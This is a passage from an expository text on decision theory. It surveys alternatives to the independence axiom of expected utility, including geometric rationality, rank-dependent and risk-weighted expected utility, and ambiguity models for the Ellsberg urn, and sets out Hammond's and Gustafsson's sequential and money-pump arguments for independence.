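A proposal from AI alignment research goes further in the same direction, to agents that actively want to randomize. In 2022 the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant proposed a rule called geometric rationality and explicitly rejected independence in its favour. The agent has several utility functions, with values between 0 and 1, and a probability distribution that gives each of them a weight. It calculates the expected utility of a lottery under each function and takes the weighted geometric mean of the results. With two equally weighted functions, this is

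V(X) = √(E₁(X) × E₂(X)),

where E₁ and E₂ are the two expected utilities. If there is only one function, the rule is ordinary expected utility. But suppose there are two functions and two outcomes, and each function gives 1 to one outcome and 0 to the other. Either outcome for certain has a value of 0, while a coin toss between them has a value of 0.5.

Garrabrant argues against independence on grounds of fairness. A married couple, Alice and Bob, make decisions as a single agent. Alice would rather live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston, and because Bob's preference is stronger, they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California, which he would love and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. They decide that if the job falls through, they will move to Atlanta. Bob already does very well in the more likely case, so it seems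 fair for Alice to get her way in the other.

In one set of utilities that fits the story, Alice gives Atlanta 0.3 and Boston and California 0.2 each, while Bob gives Atlanta 0.1, Boston 0.2 and California 1. The product of their utilities, which ranks lotteries in the same way as its square root, is 0.04 for Boston and 0.03 for Atlanta. With an 80% chance of California, it is 0.168 if Boston is the alternative and 0.180 if Atlanta is. The couple therefore prefer Boston to Atlanta, but prefer Atlanta when each city is mixed with California, which violates even the weak version of independence. The standard defence of independence assumes that what they want if the job falls through should not depend on what would have happened otherwise, but here it does. Garrabrant suggests that the same attitude could make sense for one person with several kinds of preference.

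For an agent with two equally weighted functions, this is a case of quadratic utility, since squaring V gives the product of two expected utilities. It therefore satisfies mixture symmetry, as every quadratic rule does. Unlike expected utility, the rule needs a meaningful zero point for each utility function. Multiplying all of Bob's utilities by a constant does not change the ranking, but adding 0.5 to each would put Atlanta ahead of Boston, by 0.18 to 0.14, even if California were not a possibility. An appeal to fairness therefore depends on a prior judgment about what counts as zero for each party. The couple must also be willing to go to Atlanta after learning that the job has fallen through, even though a fresh comparison of the two cities would then favour Boston.

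The table compares these theories with expected utility. "Steeper" and "flatter" describe how a single indifference curve changes from left to right.

| Theory | Axiom on mixtures | Representation | Indifference curves in the triangle | Attitude to mixing equally good lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Independence | Σ u(o)X(o) | Straight and parallel | Neutral |
| Implicit expected utility | Betweenness | The v that solves Σ u(o, v)X(o) = v | Straight, with slopes that may differ | Neutral |
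| Weighted utility | Betweenness and a condition linking different indifference sets | Σ w(o)u(o)X(o) / Σ w(o)X(o) | Straight; either parallel or meeting at one point outside the triangle | Neutral |
| Disappointment aversion (β > 0) | A weakened independence axiom that implies betweenness | The v at which expected elation is 1 + β times expected disappointment | Straight; steepest through the certain middle outcome | Neutral |
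| Local utility | None, but V is smooth | Any smooth V, with a utility function u(o; X) at each lottery | Smooth curves of any shape that do not cross | Any |
| Quadratic utility | Mixture symmetry, with no flat indifference sets | Σᵢ Σⱼ φ(oᵢ, oⱼ)X(oᵢ)X(oⱼ) | Parts of conic sections, becoming steeper or flatter | Likes or dislikes it |
| Cautious expected utility | Negative certainty independence | Smallest certainty equivalent over a set of utility functions | Straight or becoming steeper; the curve through the certain middle outcome is straight and steepest | Neutral or likes it |
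| Geometric rationality | None; the formula defines the theory | Weighted geometric mean of several expected utilities | Straight or becoming steeper | Neutral or likes it |

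## Theorems that weight outcomes by rank or by worst case

The other approach that Chew and Epstein distinguish keeps a single utility function and changes how much each outcome counts. Psychologists tried a simple form of this idea decades before economists found a version that works. In that simple form, the agent replaces each probability p with a weight R(p), where R is an increasing function with R(0) = 0 and R(1) = 1, and values a lottery X at Σ R(X(o))u(o).

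### Weighting probabilities without violating dominance

Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, shows why this formula fails. Suppose R(p) = p² and utility is the number of dollars. An even chance of $100 or $99 has a value of 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 99 = 49.75. If the better prize is lowered to $99, the agent gets $99 for certain, with a weight of 1, and the value rises to 99. With R(p) = √p, raising the $99 prize to $100 lowers the value from about 141 to 100. Every increasing R except R(p) = p produces a case like this, because the weights of two outcomes do not always add up to the weight of their combined probability.

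In *Production under uncertainty and choice under uncertainty*, Quiggin (2022) recalls that a 1977 article by Handa contained this error and that the journal received many comments pointing it out. Kahneman and Tversky used similar weights in their 1979 prospect theory, but avoided the problem by assuming that people discard dominated options before evaluating the rest. Quiggin instead changed the formula, in a theory published in 1982. He started from the idea that equally probable outcomes need not get equal weight. Suppose a worker's income is equally likely to be any amount, to the cent, between $20,000.01 and $21,000, and the worker also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a job that pays $1 million a year. The job is about as probable as an income of exactly $20,439.72, but it seems reasonable to give it a different weight.

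In Quiggin's theory, now called rank-dependent utility, the agent applies R to the probability of getting an outcome *or anything better*. List the outcomes from best to worst as o₁, …, oₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting oᵢ or better, with P₀ = 0. Then

V(X) = Σ [R(Pᵢ) − R(Pᵢ₋₁)]u(oᵢ).

The weights always add up to 1, and if R is strictly increasing they are all positive, so improving any possible outcome raises V. With R(p) = p², the $100 prize in the example has a weight of 0.25 and the $99 prize has a weight of 0.75, so the lottery is worth $99.25. If the better prize is lowered to $99, the lottery's value falls to $99, as it should.

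A convex R, one that becomes steeper as p increases, gives extra weight to the worse outcomes, and a concave R gives extra weight to the better ones. For a fair die with six different prizes, the convex function R(p) = p² gives weights of 1/36, 3/36, 5/36, 7/36, 9/36 and 11/36 from the best prize to the worst. Wakker notes that one could equally well transform the probability of getting an outcome or anything worse. The function 1 − R(1 − p) then gives the same preferences.

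### Comonotonic independence

We can describe an option by what it gives in each state, where a state might be which ticket someone draws. Two options are comonotonic if there is no pair of states where one option gives a better outcome in the first state than in the second and the other gives a better outcome in the second than in the first. Let XpZ be the option that gives, in each state, what X gives there with probability p and what Z gives there otherwise. In *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989), the economist David Schmeidler introduced a weaker form of independence, called comonotonic independence: if X ≻ Y, and X, Y and Z are all comonotonic with one another, then XpZ ≻ YpZ.

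A related condition weakens the sure-thing principle, Leonard Savage's counterpart of independence for options defined over states. Savage's principle requires that if two options have the same outcome in some state, replacing that outcome with another in both options does not change the preference between them. The comonotonic version requires this only if the replacement leaves the ranking of the states unchanged. Wakker illustrates the difference with bets on a die and an agent that considers only the worst possible payment. Suppose one bet pays at least $10 and another at least $5, and both pay $40 on a two. The agent prefers the first bet, and still does if both pay $30 on a two. But if both pay only $1 on a two, they have the same worst payment, and the agent is indifferent.

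Rank-dependent utility satisfies the restricted condition because a state keeps its weight as long as it keeps its rank. A common outcome therefore adds the same amount to the value of both options and cancels out. In the Allais choices, L2 pays $1 million on the 89 tickets and nothing on the single ticket, while L3 reverses these payoffs. These two lotteries are not comonotonic, so the condition does not link the choice between L1 and L2 to the choice between L3 and L4.

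Quiggin's first derivation of the formula from axioms contained a mistake, which he and Wakker corrected in 1994. Their axioms for a version of the theory with R(½) = ½ are completeness and transitivity, continuity, a dominance condition and a restricted form of independence, which applies to two lotteries with the same probabilities and with their outcomes listed from best to worst. At each rank, some sure outcome is as good as a coin toss between the two lotteries' outcomes at that rank. A lottery over these sure outcomes, with the same probabilities, must be exactly as good as a coin toss between the sure equivalents of the two original lotteries. Quiggin and Wakker also gave axioms for the general case, where R(½) can have other values. Wakker, Erev and Weber (1994), in *Comonotonic Independence*, describe the difference between full and comonotonic independence as exactly what separates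 expected utility from rank-dependent utility.

### Yaari's dual theory

In 1987 the economist Menahem Yaari axiomatized the case in which utility is linear in money and only R can be nonlinear. He called this the dual theory. It reverses expected utility, which is linear in the probabilities and can be nonlinear only in money. According to *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (Laeven and Stadje, 2023), Yaari's motive was that in expected utility theory an agent's attitude to wealth completely determines its attitude to risk, whereas for him these were "horses of different colors". His main example of an agent with linear utility was a firm that maximizes profit.

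Yaari's independence axiom applies to averages of payments instead of averages of probabilities. If X ≻ Y, and Z is comonotonic with both, then the agent must prefer the state-by-state average of X and Z to that of Y and Z. The restriction to comonotonic options matters because averaging can otherwise remove risk. If X pays only when it rains and Z pays the same amount only when it does not, their average is a sure payment.

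Separating the two attitudes avoids an awkward consequence of expected utility. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that an expected utility maximizer that rejects an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also reject an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large. An agent that follows Yaari's theory with R(p) = p² values the small gamble at −100 + 0.25 × 210 = −$47.50 and rejects it, but accepts the large gamble if the possible gain exceeds $3,000.

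### Risk-weighted expected utility

Quiggin and Yaari proposed theories of how people might choose. In her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Lara Buchak argues that a rational agent may choose this way. She writes the formula by starting from the worst outcome. List the outcomes from worst to best as x₁, …, xₙ. Then

REU(X) = u(x₁) + Σ R(probability of xᵢ or better) × [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)], for i from 2 to n.

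The agent starts with the utility of x₁, because it is certain to do at least that well. It then adds each further gain in utility, multiplied by R(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. This is Quiggin's sum with the terms regrouped, and Buchak calls it risk-weighted expected utility.

Buchak argues that to reason from ends to means, an agent must settle not only how much it values each end and how likely each option is to achieve it, but also how far a chance of doing very well can make up for a chance of doing badly. She holds that neither utilities nor probabilities determine this. Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that, on Buchak's view, such reasoning requires that an improvement in any possible outcome make a gamble better, but not that the improvement count in proportion to its probability. R must therefore be strictly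 increasing, but it need not be a straight line.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) illustrates the third element with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between no cups and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy the second cup as much as the first, but cares more about being sure of some coffee than about the chance of extra. Expected utility theory can represent both preferences only by assigning the second cup less utility than the first. In Buchak's theory, the first drinker has diminishing utility and the second has a convex R.

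Buchak's representation theorem needs further axioms because the requirement that every improvement count does not alone single out this formula. The agent from the earlier sections that maximizes ½p₃ − √p₁ also meets that requirement, but no choice of R and u fits its preferences. One of the further axioms says that the agent's choice of which event to bet on must not depend on the size of the prize, which fixes its probabilities. Another requires consistent trade-offs between outcomes among comonotonic options, which fixes R. Probabilities and R are then unique, and utility is unique up to its zero point and unit.

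For the Allais choices, let R(p) = p², with utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million:

| Lottery | Chance of at least $1M | Chance of $5M | Risk-weighted expected utility | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| L2 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901 | 1.09 |
| L3 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.0121 | 0.11 |
| L4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 | 0.20 |

The agent chooses L1 and L4, whereas an expected utility maximizer with the same utilities would choose L2 and L4. The agent loses 0.0199 when the chance of winning at least $1 million falls from 100% to 99%, but only 0.0021 when it falls from 11% to 10%. An agent can make the same choices without diminishing utility. With R(p) = p³ and utility linear in money, it values L1 at $1 million and L2 at about $974,000, but L3 at $1,331 and L4 at $5,000.

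In a review of *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed objects that such choices violate a plausible principle of dominance. If the agent in the table learned that the winning ticket was one of the 11 on which L1 and L2 differ, it would face a choice between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million, and it would prefer the gamble by about 1.65 to 1. If it learned that the winning ticket was one of the other 89, it would be indifferent, since both lotteries would pay $1 million. So the agent would find L2 at least as good whichever it learned, and better in one case, but it prefers L1 before it learns either.

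Buchak accepts dominance only when one option is at least as good as the other in every individual state. Here L1 is better on the single ticket and L2 is better on the ten, and grouping the 11 tickets together hides this conflict. Ahmed replies that the reasons for accepting dominance state by state are equally reasons for accepting it event by event. His example is essentially the coin toss in Machina's defence of independence, so someone who doubts the axiom will doubt the principle too. Ahmed grants that analysing the case mostly locates the disagreement. (Buchak's dispute with the philosopher Rachael Briggs concerns agents that choose in several stages.)

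### Which weightings make agents dislike mixtures

If R is convex, preferences are quasiconvex, so the agent never strictly gains by randomizing. In a mixture XpY, the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome is the average of that probability in X and in Y, weighted by p and 1 − p. Because R is convex, R of this average is at most the same weighted average of the R values. These R values weight the utility gains in Buchak's sum, so V(XpY) ≤ pV(X) + (1 − p)V(Y), which is at most the larger of V(X) and V(Y).

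The triangle shows this for the agent in the Allais table. The agent's value function is V = (1 − p₁)² + p₃², the squared distance from the right-hand corner, where the worst outcome is certain. The indifference curves are therefore arcs of circles around that corner. Mixtures of two equally good lotteries lie on the straight line between them, which runs inside the circle and closer to the corner, so the agent values each mixture less than either lottery.

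Wang and Wu (2022), in *Quasi-convexity in mixtures for generalized rank-dependent functions*, determine when the converse holds. Wakker showed in 1994 that if R is strictly increasing, preferences are quasiconvex only if R is convex. Wang and Wu prove that this also holds if R is continuous, and identify all the exceptions among the remaining functions. If R never decreases, the exceptions describe agents that value a lottery at a weighted average of the utility of its worst outcome and the utility at one fixed position in its ranking, such as the median. The result requires at least three outcomes of different utility. With only two, every increasing R gives quasiconvex preferences, because the chance of the better outcome in a mixture lies between its chances in the lotteries being mixed.

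Betweenness requires that a mixture of two equally good lotteries be exactly as good as either one. Wang and Wu's results also show that if R is continuous or strictly increasing, a rank-dependent agent satisfies betweenness only if R(p) = p. The two main families of 1980s theories therefore overlap only in expected utility.

Rank-dependent utility also falls outside Machina's theory of local utility functions, because its value function is not smooth in the required sense. For example, an agent with R(p) = p² and linear utility might face an even chance of $100 or $50. As the $100 prize falls, each dollar lost reduces the gamble's value to the agent by 25 cents. Once that prize drops below $50, it becomes the worse of the two, and each further dollar lost reduces the value by 75 cents. Wakker regards this sudden change as one of the theory's most serious intuitive difficulties.

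### Infinite weight on the worst outcome

An extremely cautious agent might follow the maximin rule and choose whichever lottery has the better worst outcome. Buchak's formula would express this rule only if R were 0 for every probability below 1. But then the agent would ignore improvements to any outcome except the worst, violating stochastic dominance and Buchak's requirement that every improvement count.

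Easwaran's solution keeps R strictly increasing but lets it rise to infinity as p approaches 1, as R(p) = −log(1 − p) does. The worst outcome then has infinite weight, so any difference in worst outcomes decides the choice. If the worst outcomes are equally good, the agent ignores them and compares the remaining outcomes, which have finite weights. Two agents who both give the worst outcome infinite weight can still differ in how cautious they are about the rest. For example, suppose one lottery gives utility 2 or 0 with equal probability, and another gives 2, x or 0 with equal probability. An expected utility maximizer is indifferent between them when x = 1. An agent with R(p) = −log(1 − p) is indifferent when x is about 0.83, and one with R(p) = tan(πp/2) is indifferent when x is about 0.73.

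An agent can also give infinite weight to the best outcome, or to both the best and the worst. If it gives infinite weight to both, it cannot compare two lotteries when one has a better best outcome and the other a better worst outcome, so its preferences are incomplete.

Easwaran checks these rules against Buchak's seven axioms. They violate two, preference richness and small event continuity, which ensure that no outcome has infinite weight. They satisfy statewise dominance and the two axioms described above that fix probabilities and R. They also satisfy an Archimedean axiom restricted to comonotonic options, which rules out infinitely long sequences of equal steps in utility between two outcomes. For finite lotteries, they satisfy the ordering axiom, which combines completeness and transitivity, as long as only one position in the ranking has infinite weight. Ordinary maximin does worse,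 satisfying several of the axioms only trivially, because most changes to a lottery make no difference to an agent that considers only the worst outcome.

### Unknown probabilities

Everything so far assumes that the agent has a definite probability for each outcome. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that people make when they lack such probabilities. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a bet pays $100 if it names that ball's colour. Most people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow".

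No assignment of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that red is more probable than black. The second implies that black or yellow is more probable than red or yellow, so black must be more probable than red. Chew and Wakker note in *The Comonotonic Sure-Thing Principle* (1996) that the Ellsberg choices violate Savage's principle where probabilities are unknown, just as the Allais choices do where they are known. The principle applies to the urn because the two pairs of bets differ only in what they pay on yellow.

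Schmeidler's theory, Choquet expected utility, replaces probabilities with a function v that assigns each event a number from 0 to 1. An event that includes another never has a lower number, but the numbers for separate events need not add up. The value of an option is Buchak's sum with v in place of R:

V(X) = u(x₁) + Σ v(xᵢ or better) × [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)], for i from 2 to n.

Schmeidler proved that preferences have this form, with a unique v, if they are complete, transitive, continuous and monotonic, they satisfy comonotonic independence, and the agent is not indifferent among all options. According to the abstract of *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, the theory covers the Ellsberg choices. For example, an agent might set v at 1/9 for black and 1/9 for yellow, but at 2/3 for "black or yellow", whose probability it knows.

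Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility, also from 1989, uses a set C of probability distributions that the agent considers possible. The agent calculates the expected utility of an option under each distribution and takes the lowest:

V(X) = min E_q[u(X)], over all q in C.

The table gives the values of the four bets, with a utility of 1 for $100 and 0 for nothing. The maxmin agent considers every mix of black and yellow balls possible.

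| Bet pays on | Possible probability of winning | Maxmin value | Choquet value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 | 1/9 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Both agents make the common choices. Some agents fit both theories. For example, the Choquet agent in the table has the same preferences as a maxmin agent that is sure the urn contains at least 10 black balls and at least 10 yellow balls.

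Two axioms distinguish maxmin expected utility. Certainty independence applies only when Z gives the same thing in every state, and requires that X ≻ Y if and only if XpZ ≻ YpZ for every p strictly between 0 and 1. Uncertainty aversion requires that if X ~ Y, any mixture of them is at least as good as either. Together with completeness, transitivity, continuity, monotonicity and the assumption that the agent is not indifferent among all options, these axioms are equivalent to the maxmin formula.

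Z must be constant because other mixtures can provide a hedge. The maxmin agent values a bet on black and a bet on yellow at 0 each. But if a fair coin tossed after the draw decides which bet it holds, it has a half chance of winning whenever the ball is black or yellow. Its probability of winning is 1/3, whatever the mix of black and yellow in the urn. Mixing a bet on black with a constant gives no such protection. An agent can therefore like randomizing between options with unknown probabilities, although an agent with a convex R dislikes randomizing between lotteries with known ones.

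One argument that such caution is reasonable uses bets on tennis. Someone may know that two players are evenly matched, or may know nothing about either. In both cases, it seems right to consider each player equally likely to win, but reasonable to bet only in the first case. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield, among others, doubts that there is a good practical reason for this attitude. Even those who accept it may find the maxmin rule too pessimistic. A common alternative ranks options by a weighted average of their lowest and highest expected utilities. In the urn example, this rule gives the Ellsberg choices whenever the lowest has more than half the weight.

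How these theories treat known probabilities depends on where the probabilities enter the model. If they are part of the description of the states, then v can transform them. Wakker's (1990) *Under Stochastic Dominance Choquet-Expected Utility and Anticipated Utility Are Identical* shows that Schmeidler's theory then becomes Quiggin's. But in the usual formulation, the outcome in each state can itself be a lottery with known probabilities. An option that gives the same lottery in every state is comonotonic with every other option, so for such options comonotonic independence and certainty independence both amount to full independence. The agent then maximizes expected utility whenever it knows the probabilities. Laeven and Stadje point out that the theory accounts for the Ellsberg choices but not for those of Allais.

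Laeven and Stadje's own theory covers both. In its maxmin version, the agent values the lottery in each state by rank-dependent utility, averages these values across states under each probability distribution it considers possible, and takes the lowest average. To allow this, they replace certainty independence with an axiom about comonotonic options, stated in terms of averaging the utilities of outcomes instead of mixing their probabilities.

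## The view that avoiding exploitation requires independence

Each of these theories gives an agent something to maximize in a single choice. Defenders of independence argue that the agent can be exploited when it makes several choices in sequence. An agent that violates the axiom may plan one course of action and then prefer another when the time comes, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Anyone who knows this can charge the agent a fee to keep it from abandoning its plan.

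### Hammond's argument from decision trees

The most general form of the argument comes from the economist Peter Hammond, who published it in 1988. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, starts from decision trees, which are diagrams of everything that can happen in a problem. At some nodes the agent chooses, at others chance decides with known probabilities, and every path ends in a consequence. A behaviour rule names the acceptable moves, always at least one, at each choice node of each tree. Hammond places three conditions on the rule:

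- Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every finite decision tree, however hypothetical.
- Consistency: at any node, the rule recommends what it would recommend if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same lotteries available, acceptable behaviour leads to the same lotteries in both.

Consistency is a version of decision-tree separability, the principle that the rational choice at a point depends only on what can still happen. Consequentialism requires that an agent choosing step by step end up with what it would have picked if it had made every decision at the start.

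Independence follows from comparing two decision trees. In the first, the agent chooses directly between the mixtures XpZ and YpZ. In the second, chance moves first, giving the agent Z with probability 1 − p and otherwise a choice between X and Y. Planning to take X in the second tree yields XpZ, and planning to take Y yields YpZ, so both trees offer the same two lotteries. By consequentialism, the agent must find the same lotteries acceptable in both trees. By consistency, if it reaches the choice between X and Y, it must choose as if it had never faced a risk of getting Z. So XpZ is acceptable in the first tree exactly when X is acceptable in a direct choice between X and Y, which is the biconditional version of independence.

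The agent with R(p) = p² from Ahmed's objection to Buchak fails this test. In a direct choice, it takes L1 over L2. But if someone draws the ticket first, and the agent chooses only when one of the 11 tickets on which the lotteries differ comes up, it takes the 10/11 chance of $5 million and so ends up with L2, even though the same two lotteries were available in both cases.

The derivation assumes that compound lotteries reduce to simple ones. Hammond builds this in by describing each plan's result as a single probability distribution over consequences. An agent that cared whether a risk came in one stage or two would not regard the trees as offering the same options.

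The same framework also implies completeness and transitivity. Completeness holds almost by definition, because X ≿ Y means that X is acceptable when only X and Y are available, and the rule always makes at least one option acceptable. A person who cannot compare a job in Lisbon with one in Oslo will still do something, and the theorem concerns what they do. For transitivity, suppose X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, and the agent must choose among all three. If Z is acceptable, so is Y, because the problem could be staged to end with a choice between Y and Z. For the same reason, if Y is acceptable, so is X. At least one of the three is acceptable, so X must be, and staging the problem to end with a choice between X and Z shows that X ≿ Z. Continuity does not follow, and Hammond adds it as a separate condition to get expected utility.

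Hammond calls consistency "almost tautological" because an agent that has reached a node faces only the rest of the tree, so a different recommendation made earlier does not bind it. If keeping a resolution matters in itself, Hammond would count keeping it among the consequences. He treats consequentialism in the same way, and admits that it becomes a tautology if anything at all may count as a consequence. Consequentialism therefore constrains choices only once someone has settled what counts as a consequence, and a defender of the Allais choices may want to count disappointment.

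Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, recasts the argument in terms of regret, using an example from Savage's discussion of his own Allais choices. A man about to buy a car for $2,134.56 considers adding a radio, for a total of $2,228.41, because the extra cost looks small compared with the car's price. Then he realizes that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio. Regret here means a mistake he could have foreseen, not bad luck or a feeling. Hammond proves that an agent's preferences allow it to avoid such mistakes in every finite decision tree if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a form of the sure-thing principle for events without known probabilities. The Allais and Ellsberg choices therefore both fail this test.

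### Money pumps and backward induction

An agent might violate Hammond's conditions without ever ending up worse off as a result. A money pump is meant to show that such an agent can end up worse off. It is a decision problem in which the agent's preferences lead it to pay for something it could have kept for free. The agent must know the whole problem in advance, because losing money to someone better informed is not a sign of irrationality.

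It also makes money pumps harder to build. The coffee drinker who prefers one lump of sugar to two, two to three, and three to one starts with a one-lump cup. A trader offers to swap it for three lumps, then the three for two, and finally the two for one, for a small fee. A drinker who considers each offer separately accepts them all and ends up with the original cup, less the fee. But a drinker who knows the whole sequence can reason backward from the last offer, a method called backward induction. The drinker would accept that offer, so accepting the second would lead to having one lump and paying the fee. The drinker prefers three lumps to that, and so makes the first trade, refuses the second and pays no fee.

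Gustafsson gets around this by charging the fee first. The trader first offers to leave the drinker alone with the one lump for a small fee. If the drinker refuses, the trader offers to swap the one lump for two, and if the drinker refuses again, the trader offers to swap it for three. The drinker would accept the last offer, so the second offer is a choice between two lumps and three, and the drinker would take two. The first offer is therefore a choice between one lump with the fee paid and two lumps, and the drinker pays. The drinker could have kept the same cup without paying by refusing every offer.

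### The Independence Money Pump

The pump against violations of independence has the same design. It works on any agent that prefers Y to X but prefers XpZ to YpZ. The same agent with R(p) = p², whose utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million, has these preferences. It values a 10/11 chance of $5 million (Y) at 2 × (10/11)² = 1.653 and a sure $1 million (X) at 1. When Y and X are each mixed at p = 0.11 with a sure $1 million (Z), they become L2 and L1, which the agent values at 0.9901 and 1.

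The agent starts with $1 million, whichever ticket comes up. Let f be the trader's fee, measured in utility.

| Node | What happens | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (choice) | The agent pays the fee and hears no more offers, or refuses | Pay: 1 − f. Refuse: 0.9901 |
| 2 (chance, after paying) | Every ticket gives $1 million less the fee | 1 − f |
| 3 (chance, after refusing) | 89 tickets give $1 million, and 11 lead to node 4 | 0.9901, given the choice at node 4 |
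| 4 (choice) | The agent keeps $1 million or swaps it for a 10/11 chance of $5 million | Keep: 1. Swap: 1.653 |

Backward induction starts at node 4, where the agent would swap, so refusing to pay leads to L2, which gives an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. At node 1 the agent compares L2 with $1 million minus the fee, and pays if the fee is below 0.0099 in utility. If its utility rises linearly between nothing and $1 million, it would pay up to $9,900.

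The payment only removes the offer at node 4. The agent could have refused to pay and then refused the swap, which would have given it the full million on every ticket. An expected utility maximizer with the same utilities would also swap at node 4, but it values L2 at 1.09, so it has no reason to prevent the swap. If its utility for $1 million were high enough for it to reject the swap, it would also have no reason to pay.

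Backward induction normally assumes that an agent would choose rationally, and trust itself to do so, even after an irrational move. This is a known weakness, because an agent need not trust itself that much. Gustafsson avoids the assumption with a case in which the agent has no further choices after the recommended move, paying the fee. Suppose that refusing at node 1 were not irrational. Then the agent could reach node 4 without any mistake, so it would choose rationally there and could foresee at node 1 that it would swap. But then refusing is worth only 0.9901 and paying is worth more, so refusing is irrational. The argument relies on the agent's rationality only at nodes it can reach without a mistake.

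One might defend the payment as the best the agent can do, since at node 1 it knows that it would accept the swap and so cannot count on refusing twice. Gustafsson accepts that paying is sensible given the agent's preferences. He objects to the preferences themselves, because they alone keep the agent from having the million for free. On his view, the size of the loss does not matter, since any payment for something the agent could have kept for free counts against its preferences.

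Ahmed has proposed a rule, self-regulation, to protect agents with cyclic preferences. It forbids any move that could lead to a result the agent would not have picked from all the available plans, unless every move could. Under this rule, the coffee drinker would refuse the fee, although Gustafsson argues that the reasoning for paying still applies. The rule does not help the agent in the Independence Money Pump. The best plan there is worth 1, paying yields 1 − f, and refusing leads to 0.9901. Both moves lead to less than the best plan, so the rule forbids neither, and the agent still prefers to pay.

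### The same conflict without a trader

Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, removes the fee and the first choice. One of a hundred tickets is drawn, and if it is one of 11 particular tickets, the agent chooses between $1 million and the gamble. Before the draw, the agent prefers the plan of keeping the million, by 1 to 0.9901. After one of the 11 tickets has come up, it prefers the gamble, by 1.653 to 1. Whichever plan it follows, at some point it prefers the other.

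This argument needs only two premises. The first, prospect guidance, is that an agent must never follow a plan, now or at any node it could still reach, if it prefers the lottery it would get from another available plan. The second, preferential invulnerability, is that if certain preferences would force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation. Gustafsson supports the second premise by arguing that rationality should not depend on luck, so the preferences are irrational even if the agent will probably never meet such a trader or draw.

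The argument depends most on prospect guidance, because it gives authority both to the preference before the draw and to the one after it. The philosopher Johanna Thoma objects to money-pump arguments that combine two such standards. An agent might aim at each moment for whatever it then prefers, or it might aim to do well by its preferences over the plans open to it at the start. Thoma argues that neither standard alone supports all the premises, and that the two conflict at node 4 of the pump for an agent that violates independence. Gustafsson replies that the argument is supposed to reveal this conflict, since the standards never conflict for an expected utility maximizer. This reply succeeds only if both standards are binding. Someone who thinks the Allais preferences are rational can accept the conflict and conclude that one of the standards is not a requirement of rationality.

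### The Constant-Outcomes Money Pump

The Independence Money Pump requires a strict preference between the sure million and the 10/11 chance of $5 million. An agent can make the Allais choices without this preference, so Gustafsson gives another pump that uses only those choices, L1 over L2 and L4 over L3.

The agent begins with a ticket whose value depends on a fair coin. Heads gives it L3, an 11% chance of $1 million, and tails gives it L2. For a fee, the trader will leave this arrangement alone. If the agent refuses, the coin lands, and the trader then offers a swap for twice the fee: L4 for L3 after heads, or L1 for L2 after tails. For the agent with R(p) = p² and a fee of 0.003, both swaps are attractive:

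| Coin | The agent holds | Value | The trader offers | Value less two fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | L3 | 0.0121 | L4 | 0.014 |
| Tails | L2 | 0.9901 | L1 | 0.994 |

The agent can foresee that it would accept either swap. But before the toss, the swaps don't improve its overall odds. The original arrangement and an even chance of L4 or L1 both give a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. The agent values this lottery at 0.305. If it refuses to pay now, it will get the lottery less two fees, worth 0.299, whereas paying now gets it the lottery less one fee, worth 0.302. So the agent pays, although it could have kept the original arrangement by refusing every offer.

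The calculation works for any agent that makes the Allais choices with some margin, because the two arrangements have the same probabilities whatever the agent's utilities are. It also requires a dominance principle, which says that if two lotteries have the same outcomes with the same probabilities, except that every outcome of one includes a further loss, the agent prefers the lottery without the loss. Assuming this principle does not make the argument circular, because the principle is weaker than stochastic dominance, which Buchak accepts.

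A version for the Ellsberg urn gives the agent a bet on "red or yellow" after heads and a bet on black after tails. One of these bets wins exactly when the other loses, so before the toss the agent has an even chance of $100 whatever the mix of balls. After heads, the agent can swap its bet for one on "black or yellow", and after tails, for one on red. Planning to make both swaps also gives it an even chance, and again it pays one fee to avoid paying two.

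The loss can be large. Take a maxmin agent that considers every mix of black and yellow balls possible and gives $100 a utility of 1. Each swap raises the value of its bet by 1/3, from 1/3 to 2/3 after heads and from 0 to 1/3 after tails. It would therefore make either swap for any double fee below 1/3, and would pay almost 1/6 at the start to prevent them. This calculation assumes that the agent treats a coin tossed before the draw the same as one tossed afterwards. If it instead valued each bet separately and averaged the results, it would value the original arrangement at only 1/6, and would refuse to pay the fee at the start so that it could make the swaps. But it would then violate the dominance principle, since it would prefer an even chance of $100 less two fees to the same chance less one.

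### From the weak version to the one the theorem needs

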